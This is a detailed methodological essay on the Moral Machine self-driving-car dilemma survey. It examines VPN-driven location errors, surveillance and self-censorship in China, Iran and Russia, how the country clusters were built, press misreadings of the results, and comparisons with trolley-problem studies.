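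Together, the two errors can change how far apart two countries appear. In the example, the real difference between the host and the country that lost VPN users is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20, but the recorded difference is 0.5925 − 0.35, or 0.2425. The gap widens because the VPN users' preferences lie between those of the two populations, so leaving them out of their own country's average moves it further from the host's. If the VPN users had an age effect of 0.25 instead, the real gap would be 0.30 and the recorded one about 0.23. Without knowing how VPN users choose, a researcher can't tell whether the data exaggerate or understate the differences between China and the West.

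VPNs could have added answers to Russia's sample as well as removed them. During the collection period, Ukraine blocked its most widely used social network, a Russian service, as infoDOCKET's *Freedom House Releases “Freedom on the Net 2017” Report* (2017) notes. That network was VK, where the Moral Machine was popular. Ukrainians who wanted to stay on VK needed a VPN, and any who chose a Russian server and then followed a link to the quiz were counted as Russian. They would have had little effect on Russia's large sample. Ukraine's figures were more vulnerable, because its VK users could have been counted in any country with a VPN server.

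The team could have caught some of these cases. VPN services usually run on machines in commercial data centres, and some databases identify those machines' addresses. A browser also reports its time zone and preferred language, so a visitor with a Dutch address, a Persian-language browser and a clock set to Tehran time would stand out. Awad and colleagues don't mention using any of this information. Recomputing the profiles without answers from data-centre addresses would show how much misplaced answers changed the profiles of the countries they were assigned to. Those answers could be reassigned to China and Iran only if time zone or language showed where they came from.

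### Whether fear of surveillance changed the answers

People who think the authorities are watching may give safer answers than they would in private, and people in Iran and China had reason to suspect they were being watched. Freedom House describes self-censorship in Iran as pervasive and reports that the authorities detained dozens of people for online activities in 2016–17. In China, penalties for sharing sensitive news and commentary ranged from five days in detention to eleven years in prison, and some of those punished had posted only in closed messaging groups. In the Xinjiang region, the authorities forced people to install an app that searches their phones for banned material, according to Freedom House.

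But the people in these cases had mostly posted something or run a group that others could read, usually about politics, religion or the conduct of officials. The Moral Machine's dilemmas gave visitors little reason to be afraid on those grounds. None of the characters was a politician, police officer, soldier or member of the clergy, and choosing between them gave visitors no way to criticise a government.

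The attribute most likely to prompt caution is whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A nervous respondent might spare the law-abiding group to look like a good citizen, which would raise the effect of lawfulness without changing the effects of age or species. Awad and colleagues found that respondents favoured lawful pedestrians more strongly in countries that score higher on the rule of law, a World Bank measure of how far people trust and obey legal institutions. A score one standard deviation higher went with an effect 3.4 percentage points larger. If fear were the main influence, the preference should be stronger where people have less protection from the state. This is only weak evidence against fear as the main influence, because countries with strong legal institutions are also richer and differ in many other ways.

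Self-censorship is more likely in the optional survey, because it asked about political and religious views. The survey always came after the thirteen dilemmas, so its questions can't have made visitors cautious about the dilemmas in their first session. Awad and colleagues were concerned instead that the dilemmas might influence the answers about politics and religion. A cautious visitor in Iran could skip the survey or claim to be more religious than they were. Either response would make the demographic record less reliable without changing the nine effects.

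Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that lack of interest, more than fear, had kept students in Beijing from reading foreign news. A payment of US$2.50 was enough to get them to visit the website of the New York Times, which was banned, and they kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. Students who were willing to do this on a connection that researchers had given them would probably not have lied about whom a self-driving car should hit. People in Xinjiang, or Iranians who knew someone in prison for running a Telegram channel, may have been much more afraid.

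Researchers could test directly whether fear changed people's choices by telling a random half of respondents in each country how their anonymity is protected and comparing the two halves' answers. I found no such test using Moral Machine dilemmas in China, Iran or Russia. On the existing evidence, fear probably affected who was willing to open a foreign website more than it affected whom they spared in the dilemmas.

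### Collecting new answers in 2026

A new survey would face more blocking than the Moral Machine did, and the change is greatest in Russia. The Russian government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russians now need a VPN to use them. A survey that spread through those platforms today and used internet addresses to locate respondents would count many Russians in other countries, an error mostly absent from the 2016–17 data.

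Iran permanently blocked Telegram in April 2018. It had been the most widely used platform open there during the original collection. Iranians kept using foreign platforms. The Atlantic Council's *Iranians on SocialMedia* (2022) cites a February 2021 poll in which 73.6% of adults used social media or messaging apps, and notes that people reached blocked platforms through VPNs and similar tools. Any survey that spreads through blocked apps will therefore record a large share of its Iranian respondents as being in other countries. The government can also cut off internet access entirely, as it did for several days in June 2025 during the war with Israel.

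GreatFire's July 2026 results show that most of the MIT addresses it tests still load in China, so people there could probably still reach a university website. This has been harder to check since China began blocking OONI's website and testing app in July 2023. No survey was found of how many people used VPNs in 2025 or 2026 in any of the three countries.

Researchers who collect new answers can avoid most of the location error by asking respondents which country they live in and comparing the reply with the location of their internet address. If the two differ, they could count the person under the stated country and report the number of such cases. They would then also know what share of a country's respondents answer through a server abroad, which is missing from the original data, and could compare those respondents' choices directly with everyone else's.

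## What the grouping of countries shows

Awad and colleagues defend their self-selected sample partly by pointing to how the countries grouped. An algorithm sorted the 130 countries by their nine effects, without data on geography or culture, and placed many neighbouring and culturally similar countries together.

### How the algorithm forms groups

The nine effects vary between countries by very different amounts. In the scatter plots that Awad and colleagues published in their supplement, the country effects for letting the car stay on course span roughly 0.1, while those for sparing humans over pets span about 0.4. Without an adjustment, the attributes with the widest spread would dominate any comparison. The team therefore converted every effect to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a country is above or below the average country on that attribute:

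z = (country's effect − average of all country effects) / standard deviation of the country effects

Suppose, with invented figures, that the average effect of age is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A country with an effect of 0.38 gets a z-score of −2, which is far below average, even though its respondents spared the young in 69% of their choices.

Standardising gives the nine attributes equal weight, even those that matter little to respondents. A difference of 0.02 in the effect of staying on course, which is one percentage point in actual choices, can count about as much as a difference of 0.08 in the effect of species. Every country also counts equally towards the average and the standard deviation, however few respondents it had.

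The next step is to measure how far apart any two countries are. The team used Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to nine dimensions:

distance(A, B) = √[(zA1 − zB1)² + (zA2 − zB2)² + … + (zA9 − zB9)²]

Two countries that are one standard deviation apart on four attributes and identical on the other five are √4, or 2, apart.

The algorithm then builds groups from the bottom up. Each country starts as a group of its own, and at every step the algorithm merges two groups, until all 130 countries are in one. Ward's rule picks the two groups whose merger adds least to the total spread within groups. If they contain nA and nB countries, the added spread is:

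nA × nB / (nA + nB) × (distance between the two groups' averages)²

Merging two single countries at a distance of 2 adds ½ × 4 = 2, while merging two groups of ten countries at the same distance adds 5 × 4 = 20, so small groups tend to merge early. The sequence of mergers forms a tree, which the analyst can cut at any height to get between 1 and 130 groups. Awad and colleagues published one version with three groups and another with nine.

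Other methods would also have been reasonable. The team compared Ward's rule with two other rules for merging groups and with k-means, which sorts countries directly into a fixed number of groups, using two measures of how compact and well separated the groups were. On the first measure, Ward's rule did better than the other merging rules for fewer than 20 groups but worse than k-means. On the second, a rule based on average distances did best for fewer than ten groups, a range that includes both published versions. The team preferred a tree because it also shows structure within the large clusters, and they describe the pattern as fairly robust.

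"The Moral Machine experiment" named the three clusters Western, Eastern and Southern after seeing which countries were in them. The names are only approximate, since France, Hungary and Morocco are in the Southern cluster and Iraq, Syria and Singapore are in the Western one.

### Where the three countries ended up

China and Iran are both in the Eastern cluster, but the version with nine groups separates them:

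| Country | Other countries and territories in its group of nine | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| China | Cambodia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Kuwait, Macao, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand | Eastern |
| Iran | Armenia, Egypt, India, Jordan, Lebanon, Macedonia, Mauritius, Nepal, Pakistan, Palestinian Territory, United Arab Emirates | Eastern |
| Russia | Belarus, Brazil, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Poland, Slovenia, Ukraine | Western |

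The group members come from the team's supplement, which leaves out countries that are not on the cultural map the team used for comparison. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) give the most convenient list for the large clusters in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, for which they looked up every country where one of the site's ten languages is official. They list China as Eastern and Russia as Western. Iran is absent because Persian was not one of the ten languages, but eight other countries in its group appear, all as Eastern. Both versions of the grouping come from the same tree, so Iran must be in the same large cluster as those eight.

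Russia's group is mostly former Soviet republics and other eastern European countries, with Brazil as the obvious exception. China's group combines countries in East and Southeast Asia with two Gulf monarchies. Iran's group is harder to explain by geography. Of Iran's neighbours, only Pakistan and Armenia are in the same group. Turkey and Azerbaijan are in a mostly Latin American group, and Iraq is in the Western cluster.

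The label "Western" also poorly describes how people in Russia answered. Russia has that label because its group merged with the groups containing western Europe and North America before it merged with the rest. Russia and the United States are in different groups among the nine.

### Agreement with other measures of culture

Awad and colleagues tested whether the groups made sense by comparing them with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map sorts countries into nine cultural groups, such as Confucian, Orthodox, Islamic and Protestant, based on the values their residents express in the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys. The team divided their own tree into nine groups to match.

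They calculated two scores. The first, purity, is the share of countries that belong to the most common culture in their group. It was 0.5888, or 63 of 107 countries. Purity allows several groups to share the same culture, so the second score uses the best one-to-one pairing of groups with cultures. It was 0.5421, or 58 countries. Both scores were far lower when they assigned countries to groups at random 1,000 times.

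The match is therefore much better than chance but far from complete. By the more generous measure, 44 of the 107 countries were in a group where another culture was the most common. Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar, for example, were grouped with the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada.

The team also measured how far each country's nine effects were from the American ones, and compared this with an index of cultural distance from the United States calculated from a large set of World Values Survey questions. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures put the countries in the same order. Countries culturally closer to the United States thus tended to have Moral Machine results closer to the American ones. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance together accounted for 18% of the variation. The cultural map and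 the distance index both draw on the World Values Survey, so they are not independent confirmations.

Measuring only each country's distance from the United States also leaves a lot out, because two countries can be equally far from it and still be very different from each other. Russia and Iran are both near the middle of the team's chart of these distances, although they belong to different clusters. China is near the far end, along with Japan and Macao.

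Awad and colleagues found a similar relationship with individualism, the degree to which a culture emphasises the individual over the group. Across 87 countries, greater individualism was associated with stronger preferences for sparing the larger number of people (a rank correlation of 0.50) and the young (0.43). China fits this pattern, since both preferences are weak there by international standards.

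The team also tested whether language had created the clusters, because people who used the same translation might answer alike. They repeated the analysis using only dilemmas in which respondents had not opened the written description. The clusters stayed largely the same, with some changes among countries linked to France, so the wording of the descriptions probably did not produce the groups. This check cannot show whether the translations affected who came to the site.

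### Whether the agreement makes up for self-selection

The agreement is good evidence that the country data are not mostly noise. If visitors had clicked at random, or if geolocation had scattered answers across the world, the algorithm would not have put Ukraine with Russia or Taiwan with China. The agreement also partly addresses Kirkpatrick's worry about how seriously visitors took the quiz, since enough of them must have answered with some care for differences between countries to appear.

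But it does not show that any country's effects are at the right level. Suppose that in every country the people who found the site had an age effect 0.15 higher than that of their compatriots. The average country would be 0.15 too high as well, so every z-score would stay exactly the same. The same is true if volunteers everywhere exaggerate the differences between countries in proportion. If the effect recorded in each country equals a × (true effect) + b, with the same positive a and the same b everywhere, then:

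z = [(a × effect + b) − (a × average + b)] / (a × standard deviation) = (effect − average) / standard deviation

Both a and b cancel out, so the algorithm's tree, the purity score and the distances from the United States would all be the same. These tests could therefore succeed even if the site had recruited the same unusual sort of person in every country.

The individualism scores rest largely on answers from employees of the computer company IBM around the world, as Awad and colleagues note. IBM's staff in a country are not a cross-section of its population, but comparing them with IBM's staff elsewhere can still show how countries differ. Comparing the Moral Machine's young, educated volunteers across countries may be useful in the same way. A correlation between the two datasets supports the order in which they rank the countries, but does not show that either sample represents a whole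 population.

The bias probably differed between countries, because the site spread through different channels in different places. Unequal recruitment changes the z-scores and could produce some of the agreement with cultural measures. If the site reached a broad public in rich countries but only a small elite in poor ones, the make-up of the samples would vary with national wealth, as individualism and many of the values in the World Values Survey do. A correlation with culture would then partly reflect who answered in each country.

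China's similarity to Taiwan is the most persuasive evidence that blocking did not drastically change who answered from the mainland. Links to the Moral Machine spread on platforms that were open in Taiwan but blocked in mainland China, so if blocking had had a drastic effect, the two profiles would probably have been further apart. Hong Kong's similarity to China is weaker evidence, because people on the mainland who used VPN servers in Hong Kong would have been recorded there, pulling its profile towards China's. Singapore is also a popular location for VPN servers, yet it is in the Western cluster, so misplaced answers from the mainland were evidently not enough to move it into China's group.

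Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan may resemble one another partly because VK, which was popular in all four, brought similar people to the Moral Machine. That explanation works less well for Poland and Slovenia, where VK was never a major network.

Iran's group provides the least support. The site had no version in Persian, Urdu, Hindi, Nepali, Armenian or Macedonian, so many respondents in half of the group's twelve countries must have relied on a second language or the pictures. These samples might resemble one another because they consist of similar people, such as students who read English. This can't be the whole explanation, since Norway and Poland had no translation either and are in other groups. If Iran had only a few hundred respondents, chance could also have strongly affected where the algorithm put it.

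### Why a cluster average is not a national preference

Some researchers judge language models against whole clusters of countries. Vida and colleagues, for instance, treat Russian as a Western language and Chinese as an Eastern one, and Kim and colleagues average across countries, weighting each by its number of respondents. Such an average can describe the individual countries in it poorly.

The clearest example is the choice between pedestrians and passengers. Awad and colleagues report a weak preference for sparing pedestrians that is about equally strong in all three clusters, but this apparent worldwide agreement hides large differences within the Eastern cluster. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* gives the ranks of individual countries among the 117 on the team's results site. Japan ranks first for sparing pedestrians, closely followed by Jordan,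 the Palestinian Territory and Iran, while China ranks 116th. The Eastern cluster's average is unremarkable because it combines countries from both ends of the ranking, which cancel out.

Japan and China are even in the same group in the version with nine groups, because the distance between countries is based on their differences on all nine attributes, and these two are close on several others. On sparing the larger group, for example, China ranks 113th and Japan 117th. China and India are both in the Eastern cluster, but on sparing people who cross legally, China ranks 9th and India 97th.

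A model with the Eastern cluster's average preference for pedestrians would therefore favour them more than China's respondents did and less than Iran's did. It could still score very well against the cluster.

### Press claims about China

Ranks and z-scores show how a country compares with others, but several news reports treated them as descriptions of what people chose. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail*, people in China are likely to spare the old over the young. Quartz reported that people in the Eastern cluster were more likely to prefer saving older people.

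The Moral Machine results site shows each country against a grey area that marks the world average. A country whose preference for the young is weaker than average falls short of the grey edge, which readers can easily mistake for a preference for the old.

The claim about age is wrong, since the age effect is positive in every country. The site's scores, as reported by Ng and Kasneci, make it possible to estimate how strong the preference is in China, which scores 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.63 for the United States. The top of the scale corresponds to an AMCE of 0.585. Ng and Kasneci's account doesn't give the bottom, but the scatter plots in the team's supplement have an age axis that does not reach down to 0.3, so every country must be above that. This gives minimum values for both countries:

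China: more than 0.10 × 0.585 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.33

United States: more than 0.63 × 0.585 + 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.48

An AMCE of 0.33 means that about 66% of choices spared the young. That is the minimum for respondents recorded in China, and the American minimum is 74%. If the bottom of the scale is higher than 0.30, both percentages rise and the gap between them falls below eight percentage points. China's rank of 115th out of 117 makes the difference seem much larger than it is.

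Other reports got this right. KQED wrote that people everywhere wanted the car to spare the young over the old, though more strongly in some clusters than in others. A World Economic Forum article (2018) said respondents in southern countries had a "relatively stronger tendency" to favour the young. Another South China Morning Post story said only that people in mainland China were less likely than others to spare the young over the old.

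The claim about pedestrians is harder to settle, because the preference is weak everywhere and Awad and colleagues give no separate figure for China. The axis for this attribute in their scatter plots includes zero but stops short of −0.1 and 0.3. China ranks second-lowest of 117 countries, so its effect is probably close to zero and could be on either side of it. Even an effect of −0.1 would mean that 45% of choices spared the pedestrians and 55% the passengers. The headline's "prefer" could therefore be true by a small margin, or false, with pedestrians slightly ahead. Even in Japan, which ranks first, fewer than 65% of choices spared the pedestrians.

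## What other samples from the same countries found

One way to check the Moral Machine's respondents is to see how other people from the same countries answered similar questions. For China and Russia, the closest comparisons use trolley problems, older thought experiments in which someone can kill one person to save five. Iran is harder to check because only one of the studies below includes Iranians, and only 235 of them.

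### Trolley problems on the Moral Machine site

In June 2017 the team added a "Classic" mode to the site, with three trolley problems in place of the self-driving cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who used this mode before March 2019.

In all three problems, an empty boxcar is rolling towards five people on a railway track, and a man can save them. In Switch, he can divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because hitting the one person stops it. In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path, which kills that person but stops the boxcar. The death in Switch is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were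 empty. In Loop and Footbridge, the death is the means of saving them, and Footbridge also requires physical force.

Respondents saw two pictures with a written description, in the same ten languages as the main dilemmas, and chose what the man in blue should do. In every country, more people approved of the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. Average approval across countries was 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge.

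China and Russia are among the 42 countries, but Iran is not. The team included every country where at least 200 people answered all three problems, so fewer than 200 people recorded in Iran did so in twenty months. Two hundred people are 0.29% of 70,000, and the same share of the main experiment's 2.3 million users is about 6,600. As a rough guess, if Iranians were as rare in the main experiment as in the Classic mode, Iran's profile comes from fewer than 6,600 people, far below the maximum of 185,000 that the published counts allow.

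The Classic mode had the same recruitment problem as the rest of the site. About 20,000 people filled in its optional survey, of whom 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. On scales from 0 to 100, they averaged 37 for conservatism and 25 for religiosity. The team again located them by internet address. The Classic mode is useful here because its results can be compared with another survey that put the same kind of problem to randomly chosen people.

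### A random sample in China, Russia and the United States

*Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas* (Ahlenius and Tännsjö, 2012) surveyed 3,000 randomly selected inhabitants of the United States, Russia and China, about 1,000 in each country. *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014) quotes that survey's results for Switch. Awad and colleagues show the Classic mode's national percentages only in a chart, but a Max Planck Society press release about the study, *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), gives some of them. The table shows the share of people who approved of the sacrifice.

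| | Classic mode, Switch | Classic mode, Footbridge | Random sample, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 32% | 52% |
| Russia | chart only | chart only | 63% |
| United States | chart only | chart only | 81% |
| Germany | 82% | 49% | not surveyed |
| Average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% | not surveyed |

In both sources, people in China are unusually reluctant to sacrifice one person for five. Support for the sacrifice is lowest in China among the three countries in the random sample. In the Classic mode, China appears to have the lowest average of the ten Asian countries, judging by the order in which Awad and colleagues list them under their chart. By the same list, the United States has the highest average in the Americas, and Russia is 21st of 24 European countries.

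This agreement supports China's rank of 113th out of 117 for sparing the larger group in the main experiment. Randomly chosen people show a similar reluctance, so it is probably not peculiar to those who play online quizzes. The support is only partial, because someone who refuses to flip the switch may care little about the numbers or may not want to intervene. A trolley problem always combines these two things, which the main dilemmas varied separately.

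The approval levels agree less well. In China, 58% of the site's visitors approved of flipping the switch, compared with 52% of the random sample. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance in that sample alone is unlikely to explain a six-point gap. On the AMCE scale, which doubles such differences, the gap is 0.12. An error of that size in an age effect would equal at least two fifths of the range between countries, excluding Guernsey and Réunion.

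The gap for Russia may be larger. According to the Max Planck Society, approval in Switch was close to Germany's 82% in most Western countries and noticeably lower only in some East Asian ones. If that is right, approval among Russia's volunteers must be well above the 63% in the random sample. Even a cautious hypothetical figure of 75% would make the gap 12 points, twice the gap in China. Russia's volunteers would then not be typical of Russians, despite the large sample.

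Unequal gaps would also distort comparisons between countries. If Russia were at 75% in the Classic mode, it would be 17 points above China there, compared with 11 points in the random samples.

### Differences in wording, age and year

Gold and colleagues point out that Ahlenius and Tännsjö asked Americans and Russians whether the person at the switch "should" flip it, but asked the Chinese whether flipping it was "morally permissible". Gold and colleagues find the comparison between countries hard to interpret because people can consider an action permissible and still think that someone should not do it.

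The difference in wording probably did not cause China's low figure. People usually call an action "permissible" more readily than they say someone "should" do it, so the Chinese wording ought to have raised approval. By that reasoning, fewer than 52% of the random sample would have agreed that the person should flip the switch. The gap between that sample and the site's Chinese visitors, who answered a "should" question, would then be wider than six points and might be as large as Russia's. But some people may think that a person should flip the switch even though doing so is morally wrong, in which case the Chinese wording could have lowered approval.

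The two studies also give conflicting accounts of what the random sample found for Russia. Awad and colleagues write that the sample did not reproduce an earlier finding that Russians approve of sacrifice less than people in English-speaking countries. But 63% and 81% are 18 points apart, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. The earlier finding covered all three problems, so perhaps Russians and Americans differed clearly on Switch but not on the other two.

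Age could explain part of the gap between volunteers and random samples. Awad and colleagues cite research finding that approval of Footbridge-type sacrifices rose over several decades and reached 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. Three quarters of the people in the Classic mode's survey were under 32, and they answered at least five years after Ahlenius and Tännsjö published their results. Both their age and the later date should raise the site's approval figures.

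*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) found a similar pattern when it compared 327 Russians with 332 people from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. All were volunteers who had found a Harvard website, where they rated 30 dilemmas about sacrificing one person for five on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In both groups, younger people accepted the sacrifice more than older people did, and men accepted it more than women did. A sample made up mostly of young men should therefore approve of it more often than the population does.

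Arutyunova and colleagues also found that Russian men were less accepting than Western men, while Russian and Western women did not differ. If that holds generally, results from a website whose visitors are mostly men will overstate the difference between Russia and the West. The evidence is weak, because a direct test of whether the national difference depended on sex was not statistically significant. The Russian group was also 73% women, which makes it very different from the Moral Machine's audience.

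In the trolley problems, people decide whether to kill someone by intervening, while in the main dilemmas they mostly choose which of two groups to save. This may explain why answers differed by age and sex here, when neither changed any preference by as much as 0.1 in the main experiment. Reweighting by age and sex may therefore matter more for trolley problems than it did for the American answers about cars.

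### Chinese students in Britain

Gold and colleagues tested whether the difference between British and Chinese people also appears when the choice has real consequences. They recruited participants through a bulletin for students and staff at the University of Leicester. Each participant read about children in a Ugandan orphanage and then watched a ball move across a screen towards photos of five of them. If the ball reached the photos, each of the five would lose a donated meal. The participant had eleven seconds to click a switch that would send the ball towards a single child, who would lose a meal instead. The researchers did deduct the lost meals from their donation.

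Of the 45 British participants, 80% clicked, compared with 49% of the 61 Chinese participants. Living abroad and working in a second language could have made the Chinese participants hesitate, so the researchers also tested people from other countries who were not native English speakers. In that group, 69% clicked, significantly more than among the Chinese participants. The difference remained after adjusting for age and sex.

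In a second experiment, 55 British and 45 Chinese participants read dilemmas in their own languages with no time limit. The Chinese participants were again less willing to sacrifice one person for five, and the difference was larger when the harm at stake was less serious than death. Slow reading or misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the first result.

These students were also volunteers. Gold and colleagues classified them by the nationality they reported, whereas the Moral Machine would have counted them under the United Kingdom. Their reluctance resembles that of the random sample in China.

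Other comparisons found no difference. Gold and colleagues describe a study by Moore and colleagues (2011) in which Chinese and American participants gave similar ratings of moral acceptability across 24 dilemmas. They also mention an experiment by Mikhail (2011), run in English, in which Chinese immigrants to the United States answered much as other people did. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) quotes a review of 14 studies that described the evidence on cultural variation as "rather mixed". Participants in the studies that found no difference judged what was acceptable or permissible, while Gold and colleagues' participants had to act or say what they would do. But the random sample showed a difference in China on a question about permissibility, so the type of question cannot fully explain why the results differ.

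Awad and colleagues suggest a social reason for the low approval in China. They compared the Classic mode's results with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, approval of the sacrifice was higher where mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Other research had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. Someone who cannot easily replace their friends therefore has more to lose by seeming cold-blooded, and may come to find such a sacrifice unthinkable. The correlations come from the site's volunteers and were driven mostly by Asian countries, so they make a cultural explanation plausible but don't rule out differences in who took part.

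Awad and colleagues also warn against treating China and the United States as typical of East and West, because approval in the United States is among the highest in the West and approval in China is among the lowest in Asia. In Vietnam, 66% approved of pushing the man in Footbridge, about twice the share in China and well above Germany's 49%.

### Laboratory samples that include Iran

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, ran the largest of these studies outside the Moral Machine site. A network of 140 laboratories in 45 countries recruited 27,502 people, mostly from university participant pools and paid online platforms. The laboratories translated the material into the local language, so Iranians did not have to answer in a foreign one. The study's supplement describes the participants from each country:

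| | People | Average age | Men | Higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,677 | 24.7 | 42.7% | 88.5% |
| Iran | 235 | 31.0 | 55.1% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 426 | 31.4 | 35.4% | 91.5% |
| All 45 countries | 27,502 | 26.0 | 30.3% | 45.8% |

The laboratories' samples did not overrepresent men as the Moral Machine's did, but they still overrepresented young and educated people. In all three countries, about nine in ten participants had higher education, twice the share in the study as a whole. If these samples agreed with the Moral Machine's, it would show that the results do not depend on one website or on mostly male respondents, but it would provide little evidence about older people or people who never went to university.

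Each participant judged one of six trolley problems and then a similar problem about a speedboat. The study tested whether people object more to a killing that requires personal force. In one version, a bystander drops a man onto the track by opening a trapdoor with a switch, and in another he pushes the man off with a pole. People in all three clusters rated pushing less acceptable than using the trapdoor. On a scale from 1 to 9, the difference was 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western.

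In the Western cluster, force mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others than when it was a side effect. The evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern cluster, where 323 people remained after exclusions. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 per cluster to detect the effect.

Bago and colleagues took their three clusters from the Moral Machine, so their study does not test whether the clusters are real. Their cluster results also describe China better than Iran or Russia. China supplied 43% of the Eastern participants and Iran 6%. Russia supplied 2% of the Western participants, so the Western result would hardly have changed if every Russian had answered differently.

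The main analysis excluded about 81% of participants, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas, failed an attention check or found the material confusing. In the Eastern cluster, 704 of 3,877 people remained for the trolley problems. If the same proportion of Iranians remained, there were about 43, or seven for each of the six problems, which is too few to show how Iranians judge any one of them. The effect of personal force remained when the researchers repeated the analysis without exclusions, but the full Iranian sample comes to only about 39 people per problem.

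A result from Bago and colleagues also weakens the case for the link that Awad and colleagues found between individualism and saving the larger group. Bago and colleagues expected people in more collectivist countries to be less willing to sacrifice one person for several, but found no evidence of this. Both results can be true, because the trolley problems in their study require someone to kill by intervening.

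The trolley studies cover a small part of the country profiles. They provide evidence about the preference for saving more people and, less directly, about the preference for letting the car stay on course. They do not test China's weak preference for the young, Iran's strong preference for pedestrians or any country's preference for people of high status.

### What people choose when equal treatment is an option

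Even a representative sample would have faced the Moral Machine's forced choices. To test how much forcing a choice affects people's answers, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people through an online panel in the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly matching the national mix of age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They randomly assigned some participants to choose between two policies for self-driving cars, such as saving women and killing men or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

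With only two options, 87.7% of respondents chose to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered as a third option. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. It was the most common answer to all eight questions except the one about saving more lives.

Bigman and Gray report that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's worldwide effects. Because their samples resembled the population much more than the site's visitors did, this seems to support the site's results, at least for the two countries. But the preferences match in direction and not always in strength. A share of 87.7% corresponds to an AMCE of 2 × 0.877 − 1, or about 0.75. That is far above the site's worldwide effect for age, 0.49, and the preference for sparing women was one of the weakest among the site's visitors. The likely reason is that Bigman and Gray asked about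 sex alone, whereas the site's visitors also saw who was crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve. Someone with a slight preference for saving women will choose them every time if the groups differ only in sex, but only some of the time if they differ in other ways too.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine team first argues that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided based on something else. If millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero.

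The size of the effect shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a share q of choices came from people who ignored age, so that they spared the young half the time, and that everyone else had an age effect of e. Then:

AMCE = q × 0 + (1 − q) × e = (1 − q) × e

Since e cannot be larger than 1, q can be at most 1 − AMCE. The reply is right that not everyone ignored age, but with a worldwide effect of 0.49, up to 51% of the choices could have come from people who ignored it completely.

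By the same calculation, people who ignored age could have made up to 67% of the choices recorded in China, where the age effect is at least 0.33. A weak national preference for the young might mean that most people lean slightly towards the young, or that a minority always spares them and the rest do not think age should count. Both possibilities produce the same AMCE, although they would call for cars to be programmed very differently.

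Awad and colleagues' second argument concerns the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions, in which the two unequal options mention killing and the equal one does not. They note that under the equal option, the car could also be said to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

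Wording may not explain all of that drop, because the second study used 843 Americans from a different online panel. Large majorities still chose equal treatment for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The clearest exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans compared a car that considered only things like the number of people and whether it had to swerve with a car that also considered age, sex and status, and 89.9% preferred the first.

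The team's third argument uses data from the Moral Machine itself. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each of nine attributes should matter. Leaving a slider in the middle meant treating both sides equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, as they had in the dilemmas. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers, which fits the weak effects of these attributes in the dilemmas.

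Social status was the exception, because visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment. The team suggests that the dilemmas revealed a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. This makes it harder to justify using the status figures as a standard, as Ng and Kasneci do.

The sliders are weaker evidence on the other attributes than the number of users suggests. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on their earlier choices, not in the middle, so anyone who made only small adjustments would seem to confirm those choices. The team partly addressed this by separately analysing the people who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern. But all of these people had volunteered first for the dilemmas and then for the sliders, and the published charts combine all countries. If the underlying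 data include country codes, researchers could count how many visitors from China, Iran and Russia chose the middle.

"Equal treatment" also leaves open how the car should decide who dies. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found that participants mainly wanted the car to be impartial, which means ignoring the victims' personal characteristics. The researchers offered them three impartial rules: choosing at random, alternating between staying on course and swerving, and always staying on course. Always staying on course was the most popular of the three.

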